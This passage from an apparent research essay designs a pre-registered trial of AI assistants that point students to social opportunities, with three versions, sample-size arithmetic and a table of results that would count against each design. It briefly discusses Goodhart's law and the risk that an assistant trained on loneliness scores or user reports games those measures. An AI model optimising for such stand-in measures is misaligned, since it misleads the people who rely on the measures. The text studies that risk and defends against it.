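Because of Goodhart's law, these measures can check a design only while nobody rewards the system or its makers for improving them. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped at about 200, and 31 per cent of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the requirement to 100, queries fell by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about nine tenths of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent.

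A company that trained its assistant on loneliness scores, or paid a product team to lower them, could expect a similar result. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn developers not to optimise for their benchmark.

The safest arrangement is for an outside group to hold the measures and tell the company only whether a design passed. The company could still try versions until one passes, so the group should limit the number of attempts and change some measures between them. The group could also rely mostly on reports from the user's friends, which are harder for an assistant to influence than the user's own.

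### A plan for the student

Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant should tell new students about places to meet people, and whether it should then press them to go. Before recruiting anyone, they would pre-register the trial by publishing its measures, its analysis and which results would count as failure. They could change the analysis later if they disclosed the change, as Zhao and colleagues did when they replaced a planned comparison of final scores with a model that used every survey.

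The participants would be first-year students who want more friends. Everyone would get the same assistant, and each hall would receive one of three versions at random:

- The plain version answers what students ask.
- The opportunity version also names a place to meet people when a student mentions a free evening or feeling alone. It checks that the place suits her budget, timetable and bus route, and mentions it once.
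- The pursuing version names the same places, but keeps following up until she reports that she has made a friend.

The main outcome would be the number of new mutual friendships after six months. The researchers would compare the opportunity group with the plain group, and the pursuing group with the opportunity group. Allowing each comparison a 2.5 per cent chance of a false positive raises the 16 in the formula to 19. If the feature changes the number of friendships by 0.2 standard deviations among students who encounter it, but only four fifths do, the average effect is 0.16, which requires about 742 people per group. Multiplying by 1.38 to account for students living in shared halls, and allowing for a fifth of participants to drop out, gives 1,280 per group, or 64 halls of 20. The whole trial would need 3,840 students from many universities.

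After six months, the researchers would switch the assistant off for two weeks. They should tell students the date well in advance. *Disrupted Companionship* cites a study of Moxie, a social robot whose maker shut it down, in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an interaction ended.

The plan would name these results as counting against a design or the argument for it:

| Result | What it would count against |
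| --- | --- |
| The opportunity and plain versions are equivalent for mutual friendships, within 0.15 standard deviations | The claim that telling students about places helps them make friends |
| Students with the opportunity version make more friends but become lonelier or less satisfied with human company | Releasing that version, despite its success on the main outcome |
| Students without the assistant have fewer friends in halls that use the opportunity version | The claim that its users' gains are gains for everyone |
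| Users of the opportunity version see fewer people than users of the plain version once both are switched off | The claim that it leaves students able to manage alone |
| The pursuing version produces more mutual friendships than the opportunity version, with no more loneliness or pressure | The view that an assistant should not pursue friendship as a target |

If students with the pursuing version reported more friends but had no more mutual friendships, that would support the worry about stand-in measures. If they did gain more mutual friendships, supporters of the conditions view would have to give up at least the claim that pursuing friendship does worse in practice. Those supporters could still object to training on such reports, because an assistant that follows a written instruction to ask again optimizes for the measure much less strongly than one trained to raise it.
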